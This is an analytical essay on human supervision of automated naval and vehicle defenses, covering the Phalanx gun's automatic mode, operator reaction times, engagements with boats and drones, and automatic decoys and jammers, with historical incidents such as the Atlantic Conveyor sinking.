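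Coordination with friendly aircraft relies more on people. Pilots can return by agreed routes, at heights and speeds unlike a missile's. An aircraft that passes to one side of the ship is also less likely to meet the gun's target criteria than one that flies straight at it. The crew needs to know which aircraft are due back, when and from where. These arrangements work less well in battle, when damaged or low-fuel aircraft may have to take the shortest route back.

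Radio warnings give an approaching pilot a chance to reply or turn away. If the Stark had sent its standard warning when a radar operator first asked to, the Iraqi jet, flying at 250 meters a second, would still have been more than five minutes away. The pilot's reply or silence could have helped the crew decide whether to change the gun's mode. But a missile can't respond to a warning, and some friendly pilots may not hear one.

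Crews have more time to clear the area before practice firing, and veterans' accounts describe how they do it. In a reader's comment on *Ready Fire Aim* (2015), a post on Chuck Hill's CG Blog, a former Coast Guard operations officer recalls that his ship fired its guns on Friday mornings, between launching and recovering its helicopter, which could help check that the area was clear and then fly well out of range. Another reader objects that such clearance makes daily practice unrealistic. These recollections describe what particular crews did and are not evidence of a rule.

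### Records and inspections afterwards

The same blog reproduces an order from Vice Admiral Thomas Rowden, who commanded the US Navy's surface forces, that required ships to practice firing every day at sea unless they had a good reason not to. Every week, ships had to report how many rounds each type of weapon had fired. To calibrate a Phalanx, crews had to fire at both the high and low rates and repeat the test if the measured aiming bias was more than one unit from zero.

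The order's monthly and exercise allowances for a Phalanx that can also fire at boats add up to 6,300 rounds a year, or 84 seconds of firing at the gun's current rate. Calibration firing checks where the bullets go, but it shows little about whether the computer will reject a friendly aircraft.

Naval Safety Command's *Afloat Weapons Checklist* (2025) has inspectors check whether crews have painted danger circles around power-driven mounts, about 18 inches beyond the farthest point that the moving weapon can reach, to protect sailors from being hit by a swinging gun. Inspectors also check whether machine guns that sailors aim by hand have cutouts, wired in place, that stop the guns from firing at their own ship.

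Investigators need a gun's radar tracks, its settings and the times of its operators' actions to judge whether it chose the right target. Such data from USS Jarrett could settle whether a person ordered the burst that hit USS Missouri. These records can also lead to better criteria for automatic fire before another accident.

### What can a supervisor do in three seconds?

Suppose a warship is near a mountainous coast with its Phalanx in automatic mode. A friendly jet flying toward the ship at 250 meters a second comes out from behind a headland 2.75 km away. If the gun opens fire at 2 km, the operator has three seconds to notice the jet, recognize it as friendly and press hold fire.

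The table gives plausible times for three operators, all alert and at the panel. The first already knows that a jet is due from that direction, the second has to check the display, and the third has to ask a colleague.

| | Knows a jet is due | Checks the display | Asks a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the track | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Understand that it is friendly | 0.5 s | 2 s | 5 s |
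| Press hold fire | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Total | 1.7 s | 3.2 s | 6.2 s |
| Rounds fired before the gun stops | 0 | 15 | 240 |

Only the operator who knew about the jet beforehand stops the gun in time. Holding fire also doesn't stop rounds already fired. The first rounds take about 1.5 seconds to reach the jet, so if an operator stops the gun half a second after it opens fire, nothing has hit yet, but 37 rounds are already in flight.

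An operator who has time to check a target can still misidentify it. Suppose an operator takes a quick look and correctly tells a missile from a friendly aircraft 80 percent of the time. In a war, 90 of 100 alerts might be missiles and 10 friendly aircraft. The operator would save eight aircraft but also stop the gun from firing at 18 missiles. In calmer conditions, with 90 aircraft and 10 missiles, the operator would save 72 aircraft and stop the gun from firing at two missiles. Letting the gun fire without checking may therefore be reasonable in wartime, even though it leaves friendly pilots unprotected.

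This case suggests that the captain needs to choose the mode, block any unsafe sectors and set the gun's speed limits before the jet appears. Someone also has to agree on the pilot's route and tell the operator. During the three seconds, the operator can only use what he already knows. After a mistaken burst, he can switch the gun out of automatic before it fires at something else.

### Why people trust the machine too much

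The table also depends on the operator paying attention, which is hard to do when nothing happens for hours. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for rare double jumps, to simulate watching a radar screen. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitoring a consistently reliable automated system missed more of its failures than people monitoring a system whose reliability varied. A gun that rarely makes errors is therefore harder to supervise in this respect than one that often does.

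The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) casts doubt on whether a person watching a complex system can effectively oversee it. It discusses Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Petrov had minutes to think, and he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the few on his screen. A Phalanx operator has less time, and a real attack might consist of a single missile.

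Bode and Watts (2021) offer the most detailed criticism of human supervision in air defense in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They used public sources to catalogue automated and autonomous features in 28 air defense systems. They also studied five incidents in which such systems hit aircraft. In three of them, the systems shot down airliners, over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. In the other two, both in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries hit friendly aircraft.

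Bode and Watts conclude that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. Operators have less to do, but their remaining task is "impossibly complex" because they have to judge a fast machine's decision under pressure and with little time. Bode and Watts also argue that decades of use have made this reduced role seem normal, although governments never openly agreed to it, and that this undermines international talks about how much control people should keep over weapons.

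They argue that control is meaningful only if the operator understands how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, knows enough about the situation, can question the machine's choice instead of trusting it too much, and can stop the attack. They want international law to require these conditions. Training is necessary, they add, but can't remove the limits on what a person can do.

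In the three-second case, an operator might understand the gun perfectly and still lack the time to question its choice. But the five incidents are weaker evidence about close-in weapons than about air defense in general. None involved a CIWS, and the researchers chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so we can't infer from them how often supervision succeeds. The 1988 case is also partly counterevidence, since the crew of USS Vincennes would have done better to trust their computer.

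### Is setting the limits in advance a form of control?

The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* argues that looking only at the last decision misses the control that people exercise earlier. Designers shape what a weapon can attack, and planners decide whether to use it in a particular area. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that having a person in the loop sometimes makes a system perform worse, and gives ship self-defense as an example.

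This is a good reply to anyone who thinks control has to mean approving each shot. A captain who switches a gun to automatic for ten minutes, in open water, against fast objects heading for the ship, has made a real decision about the use of force. Bode and Watts recognize limits on place, time and target type as part of human control, but they consider the operator's role in each engagement decisive. Their disagreement with the reply is about how well people can predict what the weapon will encounter.

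A captain at sea can often predict what could reach the ship in the next few minutes. If the ship's radar can detect a high-flying jet 130 km away, an empty screen means that no such jet flying at 250 meters a second can arrive for almost nine minutes. A jet near the surface may stay hidden until it is roughly 30 km away, which leaves only two minutes. The captain's decision to leave a gun in automatic is sound only while the radar information is current, so someone has to keep updating it. A gun left in automatic overnight because the sky was clear at sunset is under much weaker control, even if the captain set the same limits.

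### Which safeguards work for vehicles?

An army can certify an active protection system much as a navy certifies a gun. NDIA's slides describe an Army Fuze Safety Review Board that certifies fuzes for Army munitions, which would matter for an explosive interceptor like Iron Fist's. A Department of Defense manual requires the services' safety boards to review joint weapons together, and the Army and the Marine Corps have both tested Trophy on their tanks. These reviews can reduce accidental firing, but they can't keep people away from the tank.

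Armies could also limit automatic fire through rules on authorization, for instance by allowing automatic mode on a road outside a town but requiring a senior officer's permission to use it beside infantry or in a crowded street. No army seems to have published rules for vehicle systems as detailed as the US Navy's weapon postures. A tank crew also can't take several minutes to install firing devices, because an ambush may be over in less than a second.

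Trophy's safety zones are equivalent to blocked sectors, but a tank turns corners and people move around it. Its crew can warn nearby soldiers by radio that the system is on. Civilians may not hear or understand a loudspeaker warning, and they may have nowhere to go. The crew can hold fire only between interceptions. An army could still require the system to record its settings, radar tracks and shots, which would help investigators find out whether an interceptor or the enemy's warhead injured someone.

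The greatest difference is how long a commander can rely on what he knows. A captain with a clear radar screen may have minutes before a friendly aircraft can come within the gun's range. A tank commander may send a drone to check that a street is empty, but someone can step out of a doorway into the danger area a second later. The commander can still decide whether to enter the street and whether to leave the system on, but he has to assume there are people he can't see.

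## Why do operators take back the decision against boats and drones?

Boats and small drones approach a warship slowly enough for a person to decide whether to shoot. They also require more human judgment than missiles do, because speed and heading are fairly reliable for identifying a missile but hardly help distinguish an attack boat from a fishing boat.

### Why the missile filter fails

Each of the three main tests in Phalanx's target criteria gets much weaker against boats.

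The first test is whether the object is getting closer. When a warship sails toward an anchored fishing boat at 10 meters a second, the distance between them shrinks half as fast as if an attack boat were approaching a stationary ship. The computer can subtract the ship's own motion, but a measurement error of 3 meters a second is 1 percent of a missile's speed and 15 percent of an attack boat's.

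The second test is whether the object could still turn and hit the ship. A missile flying at 300 meters a second and turning at five times the acceleration of gravity has a turning radius of about 1.8 km, so one crossing 1 km in front of the ship can't turn sharply enough to hit it. A speedboat doing 20 meters a second can turn within about 130 meters. The test therefore excludes almost no boats in the area, because nearly all of them could still turn and ram the ship.

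Speed is the only factor left. The Navy hasn't published the gun's real limits, so the settings in the table are invented. Each row also includes everything in the rows above it.

| Minimum speed | Threats it admits | Harmless objects it admits |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | Anti-ship missiles | Friendly jets |
| 40 m/s | Propeller-driven attack drones | Helicopters in flight, light aircraft, patrol planes |
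| 15 m/s | Attack boats, small drones | Speedboats, fast fishing boats, many birds |

Harmless boats also far outnumber attackers. Suppose 1,000 harmless boats pass close to a warship for every attacker, and an automatic filter rejects 99 percent of the harmless ones as targets. The gun would still fire at ten harmless boats for each attacker. Better radar wouldn't help much, because attackers and fishermen may use the same kind of boat.

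### What Block 1B added

According to FAS, Phalanx Block 1B has an infrared camera on the side of the mount and a video tracker that can lock on to an object in the picture and follow it by day or night. RTX says the new control stations let operators track and identify targets by eye before engaging them.

The gun changed too. General Dynamics (2017) describes barrels 18 inches longer than the originals and much thicker, with a brace and a muzzle restraint to keep the bullets closer together. A newer cartridge has a penetrator with 50 percent more mass.

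Block 1B first went to sea in 1999, a year before the bombing of USS Cole, so the bombing can't have prompted the design. USNI News' *Navy Swaps Out Anti-Swarm Boat Guns on DDG-1000s* (2014) traces the Navy's acute concern about swarms of small boats to the bombing and to Iran's growing fleet of attack craft.

Public descriptions cover the equipment better than the procedure, but an engagement probably goes roughly as follows. A lookout or the ship's radar detects a boat 2 km away, heading for the ship at 20 meters a second. The combat information center assigns it to the Phalanx operator, who turns the mount until the boat appears on his screen and sets the video tracker on it. That might take five seconds. He spends another 15 seconds looking for weapons, fishing gear or passengers while someone else sends a radio warning. The crew then waits 30 seconds for an answer, and the officer in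 charge takes ten seconds to decide. The boat is now 800 meters away, and the operator fires when he gets the order.

Phalanx's camera is attached to the gun mount, so operators have to point the gun at a boat to look at it with the camera. The people in the boat may take this as a threat. In early 2026, the US military included "weapons trained at U.S. forces" in a list of Iranian conduct it would not tolerate, according to Good Morning America.

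### Must a person order every shot?

No public Navy document seems to state outright that a person must order every shot at a surface target, but the evidence suggests that crews use the gun this way. The Navy's training texts describe automatic fire for missiles and fast, low-flying aircraft, and introduce the surface mode separately, as something the camera made possible. The manufacturer also emphasizes identifying a target before engagement, which would make little sense if the gun fired at boats on its own. The term "automatic acquisition" in the video tracker's name refers to following the target and doesn't imply permission to shoot.

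The Navy made a similar choice when it needed a gun for several new ship classes that could stop small, fast boats and slow, low-flying aircraft. It picked a 30-millimeter weapon that a sailor operates from a console or at the turret, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 46*. This evidence doesn't prove that Phalanx's software would block an automatic shot at a boat, since the restriction could be a rule that the crew follows.

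Whether the operator makes the decision to fire on a drone depends on the drone's speed. A slow drone fails the missile criteria, so the operator has to find it with the camera and treat it much like a boat. A jet-powered drone that flies at the ship like a missile can meet the criteria, and in automatic mode the gun would then fire without human approval. Phalanx's practice targets are often drones of this kind. A policy that required human approval "against drones" would therefore have to specify which drones it covers. Otherwise, a crew would have to switch off automatic mode and lose its protection against missiles.

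### Time gives the decision back, and numbers remove it

A boat at 20 meters a second takes 100 seconds to cover 2 km, and a drone at 50 meters a second takes 40. The table compares both with a subsonic missile, using 500 meters as the last useful distance for shooting, as in the earlier missile calculations. It assumes that the operator needs 15 seconds to identify a target and five to aim and fire a short burst, and it includes no time for warnings.

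| | Boats at 20 m/s | Drones at 50 m/s | Missiles at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 2 km | 100 s | 40 s | 6.7 s |
| Time before they are within 500 m | 75 s | 30 s | 5 s |
| Targets one gun can engage if the operator identifies each | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Targets one gun can engage if one order covers the whole group | 15 | 6 | 1 |

One operator has plenty of time to check a single boat, but four boats arriving together are too many to check individually, and so are two drones. An officer can restore much of the operator's capacity by declaring the whole group hostile and letting the operator fire at one target after another. But the officer is then deciding about a group in advance, which resembles switching the gun to automatic. If one boat in a group of fifteen belongs to a fisherman trying to get out of the way, it's possible that nobody will notice.

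An attack that mixes boats and missiles is worse, because the missiles are a reason to leave Phalanx in automatic mode while the boats require an operator to aim it. If the operator is studying a boat to the left when a missile comes from the right, the mount may need almost two seconds just to turn around. The destroyers USS Truxtun and USS Mason faced a mixed attack in the Strait of Hormuz on 4 May 2026, when they came under fire from fast boats, missiles and drones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Two US destroyers transit Strait of Hormuz under Iranian missile barrage* (2026).

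Slow targets also leave little time if the crew detects them late. In June 2025 the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner, which was helping to defend Israel, hit an attack drone with a missile less than a mile away. A second drone, which became visible behind it only after the hit, was already too close for the ship's missiles, according to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026). At 50 meters a second, that drone was about half a minute from the ship. The article says the combat management system chose how to engage it. Somebody may still have approved the choice, but would have had little time to consider alternatives.

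### A gun that leaves the shot to the crew

A ship can also use a different gun against boats and drones. The Mk 38 began in the late 1970s as a 25-millimeter cannon that a sailor aimed by hand on deck. After the Cole bombing, the Navy bought a version with remote control, a stabilized mount, an infrared camera and a laser rangefinder. TWZ's *Navy Destroyer Packs New ‘Piggy-Backed’ Point Defense System* reports that this version hit two to three times as often in testing. The next version separated the camera from the gun, so operators could examine a boat without pointing a weapon at it.

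The latest version, the Mod 4, has a 30-millimeter cannon with a heavy machine gun on top and a sight elsewhere on the ship. According to Naval News' *U.S. Navy and Coast Guard Moving to Adopt Mark 44 30mm*, operators mainly control the gun from a console inside the ship, but a sailor can fire it using handles on the mount if necessary. The gun can also use shells that burst in the air, according to Baird Maritime's *US Navy unveils upgraded MK 38 30mm autocannon system*, which helps against small drones because the shells don't have to hit them directly.

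Part of the gun's appeal is its range. The U.S. Navy lists an effective range of 2,500 yards for the older 25-millimeter versions, about 800 meters more than Phalanx's. A boat moving at 20 meters a second would take 40 seconds to cover that extra distance, so the crew can wait that much longer and still be able to shoot. The Mod 4's bigger shells should reach even farther.

The Mod 4 could not replace Phalanx against missiles, though, because it fires at most 200 rounds a minute. In the five seconds available against a subsonic missile, it would fire about 17 rounds to Phalanx's 375. The Navy plans to use missile launchers for that job. According to TWZ, the Navy is working to replace Phalanx on all its Arleigh Burke destroyers with launchers for the Rolling Airframe Missile.

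A gun that is remotely operated now could also be automated later. The Mod 4 connects to the Aegis combat system, which can supply it with targets from the ship's radar. No public description mentions automatic fire, but a connected gun is probably easier to automate than one without a computer, and a navy that expects swarms has a reason to automate it.

The gun has little track record so far. It engaged surface and aerial targets in a test in July 2022. USS Mustin received one in 2024 and still appeared to be the only American warship with one in September 2026. SlashGear's *The US Navy Is Upgrading Its Destroyer Deck Guns* reports that the Navy ordered 22 more for $197 million on 7 October, though the article gives the wrong caliber for Phalanx.

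### What crews have actually used

No Phalanx or Mk 38 on an American warship is confirmed to have destroyed a hostile drone or boat since 2023. The one confirmed Phalanx kill, by USS Gravely, was of a missile. Crews have mostly used longer-range weapons.

American ships in the Red Sea fired 220 missiles and 160 rounds from their five-inch main guns in about 15 months, according to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane said in *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) that USS O'Kane used its five-inch gun successfully against drones while protecting merchant ships. Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* reports that ships turned to guns when drones were too close for missiles. The Navy's tally doesn't list Phalanx, although USS Gravely fired its Phalanx in that period, so close-in guns may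 have shot down drones without being counted.

Aircraft handled much of the defense against boats and drones in the Gulf in 2026. In February, an F-35C shot down an Iranian drone approaching the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln (ABC News, *US fighter jet shoots down Iranian drone approaching US aircraft carrier*, 2026). In May, Sea Hawk and Apache helicopters destroyed Iranian small boats (Fabey, *Blockade continues as US offers to assist commercial ships*). American forces shot down four attack drones near the Strait of Hormuz in June, but Stars and Stripes (2026) did not name the weapon. A helicopter can inspect a boat many kilometers from the ship, which gives the crew far more time to decide than any camera on a gun mount.

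### Has more time led to better decisions?

The best case for leaving the decision to operators is the Iranian cargo ship Touska, which tried to run the American blockade in April 2026. According to CENTCOM, USS Spruance disabled the ship's propulsion only after it had ignored warnings for six hours. Spruance's crew could identify the ship and use limited force. But a cargo ship sailing toward a port at 17 knots is a much easier problem than a speedboat heading for a destroyer.

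In other cases, people made the wrong decision even though the targets were far slower than a missile. The men who bombed USS Cole brought their boat alongside in plain view, and 17 sailors died because nobody recognized it as a threat. In July 2012, a security team on the supply ship USNS Rappahannock made the opposite mistake off Dubai, firing a heavy machine gun at a small boat and killing an Indian fisherman. The Navy said the boat had ignored warnings, while survivors said there had been none. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles over the Red Sea at a drone that turned out to be American, but both missed.

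Even when they have time to spare, crews often judge a target by the same signs that an automatic gun uses. The American list of unacceptable Iranian conduct includes "highspeed boat approaches on a collision course", which is close to a test of speed and heading. *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time* (Correll, 2023) reports that in December 2023 the ship shot down a drone flying toward it, although officials were not sure that the ship was the target. The military said the drone near the Lincoln had "unclear intent". Firing on such weak evidence is easier to justify when the target is a drone rather than a boat, because nobody is aboard. The operator mainly has to make sure that it isn't a helicopter or a light aircraft.

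Extra time against a boat is useful only if the crew learns something from it. Suppose that one in 100 fast approaches is an attack, that nine out of ten harmless boats turn away when warned, and that attackers never do. If a boat keeps coming after one warning, the chance that it is attacking rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. After a second warning it is about 50 percent, and after a third about 91. The crew has 75 seconds before a boat gets within 500 meters, which is enough for three warnings if it allows 25 seconds for each. But these figures assume that a harmless boat that ignored one warning is still 90 percent likely to turn away at the next. A fisherman who couldn't hear the first warning over his engine probably won't hear the next two either, so the chance of an attack after all three may still be close to 9 percent.

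## Why do automatic decoys and jammers meet so little objection?

Many ships and vehicles also carry soft-kill defenses that can release decoys or start jamming without a person's approval. The debate about autonomous weapons rarely mentions them. American policy waives senior review for autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. Unlike the waiver that covers Phalanx, this one doesn't require an operator to supervise. These defenses usually do little harm when they go off by mistake. But a missile that misses its target can hit something else, and in 1982 two such missiles killed twelve people on a ship that the attackers had probably not aimed at.

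### What each method does to a missile

Many anti-ship missiles find their target with a radar in the nose that switches on for the last few miles. A cloud of chaff gives that radar a false echo. If the crew fires chaff before the missile's radar comes on, the cloud appears as an extra target. If the missile has already locked on to the ship, the cloud has to open close beside the ship, so that the radar receives both echoes together and follows the stronger one as the ship moves away.

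Chaff works less well than it used to. Valpolini (2025), in *DSEI 2025*, reports that the newest missiles have software that identifies ships too precisely for a shapeless cloud of chaff to divert them. The German company Rheinmetall is therefore developing small drones that fly in formation and imitate the radar echo of a ship's superstructure. A frigate would need eight to ten drones, which would stay up for one or two minutes.

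Infrared flares do the same job against missiles that home on heat. A simple heat seeker turns toward the brightest source in view. A seeker that forms an image can reject a single bright point, so Rheinmetall's *Protection systems* advertises naval decoys that give off heat across the same bands as a ship.

Nulka is an Australian and American decoy rocket that hovers. According to Lockheed Martin's *Nulka*, it amplifies the missile's radar signal and sends it back to imitate the echo of a large ship. This false echo first overlaps the real one, then moves slowly away and draws the missile with it. More than 122 American ships had the system by 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 53* (2019). However, Defense.info's *Updating the Nulka Anti-Ship Defense System* notes that very little public evidence exists of how well it works.

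Vehicles mostly use smoke and jamming. Multispectral smoke blocks infrared light and lasers as well as the missile operator's view. Jamming works on missiles that the launcher steers by tracking a light on the missile's tail. The operator keeps a sight on the tank, and the launcher measures how far the missile has strayed from the line of sight and sends it corrections. A jammer on the tank imitates the light, so the launcher measures the wrong position and steers the missile off course. Laser dazzlers blind the optical seekers that some missiles carry.

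A jammer on the tank can do little against a missile like the Kornet, which follows a laser beam and has a receiver that faces back toward the launcher. Smoke can still hide the tank from the person aiming the beam. None of these methods can turn aside an unguided grenade that is already in flight.

### From warning to release

Rheinmetall's naval decoy system, MASS, comes in a version for ships without their own warning sensors. Mönch's *14 Nations Now Use Multi-Ammunition Softkill System* lists that version's parts: radar and laser warning sensors, a control unit, and a variable number of launchers that Rheinmetall's firing algorithms control. When a sensor detects a missile's radar, the control unit determines where the missile is coming from and which decoys suit it. The launchers then turn and fire a pattern of decoys. One type imitates a ship's echo from up to 850 meters away for more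 than a minute, long enough for a subsonic missile to fly 18 km.

Army Recognition's *NAVDEX 2019 : Rheinmetall MASS naval countermeasures system* (2019) calls MASS "fully automated". That could mean the system releases decoys by itself, or only that it does everything else once an operator approves. Lockheed Martin states more clearly that a ship's electronic warfare or weapons control system can launch the Nulka decoy automatically or on an operator's command. Nulka needs only the incoming missile's bearing, so the ship can launch it before anyone knows the missile's range or speed.

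The Russian Shtora-1, which entered service on the T-90 tank in 1993, responds to lasers, which many weapons use to measure the range to a tank or to guide a missile. According to Army Guide's *Shtora-1*, a sensor detects the laser, the turret turns toward it automatically, and launchers fire smoke grenades in that direction. Defense Update reports that the smoke screen is 20 meters wide and forms 50 to 80 meters from the tank within 1.5 to 3 seconds. A missile flying at 250 meters a second covers 375 to 750 meters in that time, so smoke helps much more against a shot from 3 km than against one from a few hundred meters.

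Shtora's two infrared jammers transmit continuously while they are on, rather than only after a warning. Their lamps last only 50 hours, so a crew can't leave them running for a whole campaign. The crew can choose fully automatic, semi-automatic or manual operation. The manufacturer claims that Shtora makes a hit three to five times less likely, depending on the weapon, but Army Guide cites no tests.

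The German MUSS also has sensors that detect the missile itself. A central unit then triggers the jammer, the smoke or both, according to ASDNews' *Hensoldt Develops "MUSS 2.0"* (2021). EDR Magazine's *Hensoldt presents further developed fully autonomous self-protection system MUSS 2.0* (2024) says the newer version can rank several threats and respond "semi- or fully autonomously". In *MUSS 2.0*, Hensoldt calls it the only mature, fully automated soft-kill system on the market. Shtora's automatic mode is decades older, so the claim depends on what counts as mature.

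The most familiar automatic decoys are the flares that military aircraft drop. According to DOT&E, the US Army's Common Missile Warning System detects an approaching heat-seeking missile, warns the pilots and automatically triggers the release of flares. A shoulder-fired missile may reach a helicopter within a few seconds, so a pilot who had to spot the missile before releasing flares would often be too late.

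### The price of a false alarm

A decoy launcher doesn't aim at anybody. A false alarm usually uses up only a cartridge, and the crew can fire another at the next alarm. The crew can therefore set the launcher to respond to weak evidence, such as a single radar signal from an unexpected direction. A gun that fired on the same evidence would endanger every aircraft with a similar radar.

The costs are not identical, though.

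| Defense | What a false alarm uses up | What else it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Chaff | A few cartridges | Give other ships' radars a false target |
| Nulka | One rocket, from at most 12 aboard | Draw attention to the ship |
| Smoke grenades | Part of a small supply | Block the tank's own sights and give away its position |
| Infrared jammer | Some lamp life | Very little |
| Aircraft flares | A few cartridges | Start a fire if they reach the ground burning |
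| Phalanx | About 100 rounds per burst | Hit a friendly aircraft or ship |

False alarms that hurt nobody still use up decoys, which can leave a crew without any when a real missile arrives. Suppose one alarm in 50 is a real missile and a ship fires four decoys at each alarm. The largest standard MASS installation has six launchers with 32 decoys each, enough for 48 alarms. If nobody reloads, there is about a 38 percent chance that the ship will use them all before the first real missile arrives. For a small ship with one launcher, the chance is 85 percent.

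Public test reports confirm that false alarms have been a problem, but they give few numbers. *Missile and Laser Warning System, AN/AAR-47(V)2* reports that an upgraded aircraft sensor detected all 12 missiles fired in live tests, a result consistent with a true miss rate of up to 22 percent. It also reports considerably fewer false alarms than with the older software, but gives no figure for the reduction.

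The Common Missile Warning System had similar trouble. According to DOT&E, the Army spent May to August 2005 assessing changes to reduce the system's false alarms and adopted software tailored to the area of operations at the time. DOT&E later judged the system effective and suitable for combat in Iraq and Afghanistan (*Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures / Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)*). The Army apparently fixed the problem, or at least reduced it to a level crews could tolerate.

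The standard was much stricter when the United States considered protecting airliners from shoulder-fired missiles. In Avionics' *QA James Tuttle Counter MANPADS Moves Forward* (2006), James Tuttle, who worked on the government's program, said the goal was one false alarm in a million flight hours. The Department of Homeland Security counted more than 6,000 aircraft in the American fleet and said a false alarm would raise "significant questions about the safety on the ground". If each aircraft flew eight hours a day, a system that met the goal would still produce about 18 false alarms a year, many of them near airports and cities. Automatic flares meet little objection largely because aircraft seldom release them over people who have no part in the war.

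### The Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships that included the aircraft carriers HMS Hermes and HMS Invincible. Both hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that the British government had requisitioned to carry aircraft and stores. Twelve people died, including the captain, and the fire destroyed ten helicopters. The ship had no decoys or anti-missile guns of its own.

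The official account is in Hansard's *HC Deb 25 April 1983 vol 41 cc264-5W* (1983). A minister told Parliament that the ships had taken standard measures, including firing chaff, and that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" but locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area. He did not claim that chaff had steered them there. The questioner had attributed to a British admiral the stronger claim that the British had deflected missiles aimed at Hermes.

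The website *Atlantic Conveyor* gives a more detailed reconstruction, based on research by Gordon Brooks. Hermes and the frigate HMS Ambuscade fired chaff, which the wind carried to the northeast. The missiles may have followed it briefly, but then searched again and found two large ships ahead. Hermes had turned her bow toward the missiles to present a small radar echo. The Atlantic Conveyor was almost side-on, exposing most of her 212-meter length rather than just her 28-meter width.

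The ship was side-on to the missiles because of an order from Hermes to turn to port onto a course of 040 degrees. The missiles were coming from 310 degrees, so the safest course was 130 degrees, a 40-degree turn to port that would have put her stern toward them. Brooks thinks someone may have confused "port 40 degrees" with "port to 040". Neither the admiral in command nor the captain of Hermes could explain the order when Brooks asked them.

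If Brooks is right, the chaff mattered less than the turn. His explanation of the order is a guess, but it fits the courses well. The attack killed more people than all five known Phalanx accidents combined, and it might have killed far more if the missiles had hit Hermes, which had well over a thousand people aboard.

Requiring approval for each release would probably not have helped. Any officer would have fired chaff at two approaching Exocets, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the launchers fired automatically. The crews needed a plan for where the missiles would go next. A missile that flies through a chaff cloud at 300 meters a second travels another 9 km in half a minute. If its radar searches 10 degrees to either side, it scans a strip 1.8 km wide at 5 km ahead, and any ship there is a possible target.

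The same problem exists on land. Hensoldt claims that MUSS minimizes collateral damage by defeating missiles far from the vehicle, but a jammed missile still has a live warhead when it comes down. It will probably hit the ground in open country, but in a town it may hit a house. A hard-kill system at least stops the missile at a known place near the tank.

### Fires and radio jamming

Flares have caused serious damage on the ground. In May 2007, an F-16 on a training flight dropped flares over a range at Warren Grove, New Jersey, and started a fire that burned about 17,000 acres and destroyed several homes. The pilot released the flares manually and too low, but a sensor that released them by mistake at the same height over dry forest could have the same result. Smoke can also be a fire hazard, since Shtora's maker claims its cloud is hot enough to attract heat-seeking weapons.

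Jamming can affect people much farther away. In January 2007, a US Navy communications exercise in San Diego harbor accidentally blocked GPS signals for about two hours, and emergency pagers at a naval hospital stopped working. Infrared jammers like those on Shtora and MUSS pose hardly any such risk because they act only on sensors that face the vehicle. A powerful radio jammer that started automatically near a port or an airport would be harder to justify, because its false alarms would affect people who had no way of knowing the cause.

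### One controller for both

Armies increasingly combine soft-kill and hard-kill defenses. Elbit offers a laser jammer with Iron Fist, and Hensoldt can add interceptors to MUSS. The US Army's Modular Active Protection Systems (MAPS) program went further and developed a common controller that accepts sensors and countermeasures from different companies. According to Dean, the controller's software identifies the threat and selects the best response.

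The program began in 2014, and its first physical test, in April 2017, used only soft-kill equipment. *U.S. Army conducts first physical test on modular active protection systems* (Cobb, 2017) reports that the connected parts detected a threat, computed a response and defeated it. In 2021 the Army gave Lockheed Martin $30 million to integrate the kit and test it on four types of vehicle. Dean found no announced date for fielding it.

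Soft-kill defenses usually have to act first. Smoke needs up to three seconds to form, and a jammer needs time to push a missile far enough off course, while Trophy fires only when the missile has almost reached the tank. This order also makes sense because jamming by mistake does less harm than firing an interceptor by mistake. The controller can start jamming on weak evidence, then fire an interceptor only if the missile is still going to hit. Each successful jam saves an interceptor and avoids exposing nearby infantry to its fragments.

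But soft-kill can interfere with hard-kill. Smoke that blocks infrared light also blocks the view of the infrared sensors that Iron Fist uses alongside its radar. A jammed missile may swerve, which makes its path harder to predict. If it starts turning at twice the acceleration of gravity half a second before impact, it ends up about 2.5 meters from its predicted position.

A jammer can make a tank safer even if it makes the interceptor somewhat less effective. As a rough example, suppose jamming alone defeats 60 percent of guided missiles and an interceptor alone stops 85 percent. If neither affects the other, 6 percent get through both. If the missiles that resist jamming swerve enough to cut the interceptor's success rate against them to 70 percent, 12 percent get through, which is still fewer than the 15 percent that would get past the interceptor alone. If that success rate fell below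 62.5 percent, the tank would be safer without the jammer.

Ships face a similar conflict. Chaff works best if the ship turns its bow or stern toward the missile, but on frigates of USS Stark's class that could put the missile in the Phalanx's blind zone. Lockheed Martin claims that the Nulka decoy works however the ship maneuvers, which would leave the captain free to turn so that the gun can fire. Chaff can also draw fire from other ships' guns, as it did when USS Jarrett's Phalanx fired at chaff from USS Missouri. Crews must also keep decoys ready, which the Stark's crew had not done when the Exocets came.

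A shared controller also makes the choice of settings more important. If one switch puts the whole system in automatic mode, a crew that wants automatic smoke while infantry are beside the tank also gets automatic interceptors. Separate settings would let the crew leave the jammer on and block the interceptor on the side where the infantry are. A jammer's good safety record doesn't justify letting an explosive charge fire under the same setting.

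## What changes when the weapon is a laser?

A high-energy laser is very cheap to fire, like a decoy launcher, but it is a hard-kill weapon that burns whatever it hits. The beam runs on the ship's electricity, and the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026) puts the cost of a shot at about $1 to $10. Because the laser has no magazine to empty, the crew's main limit is the time available to engage targets.

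### How the beam destroys a target

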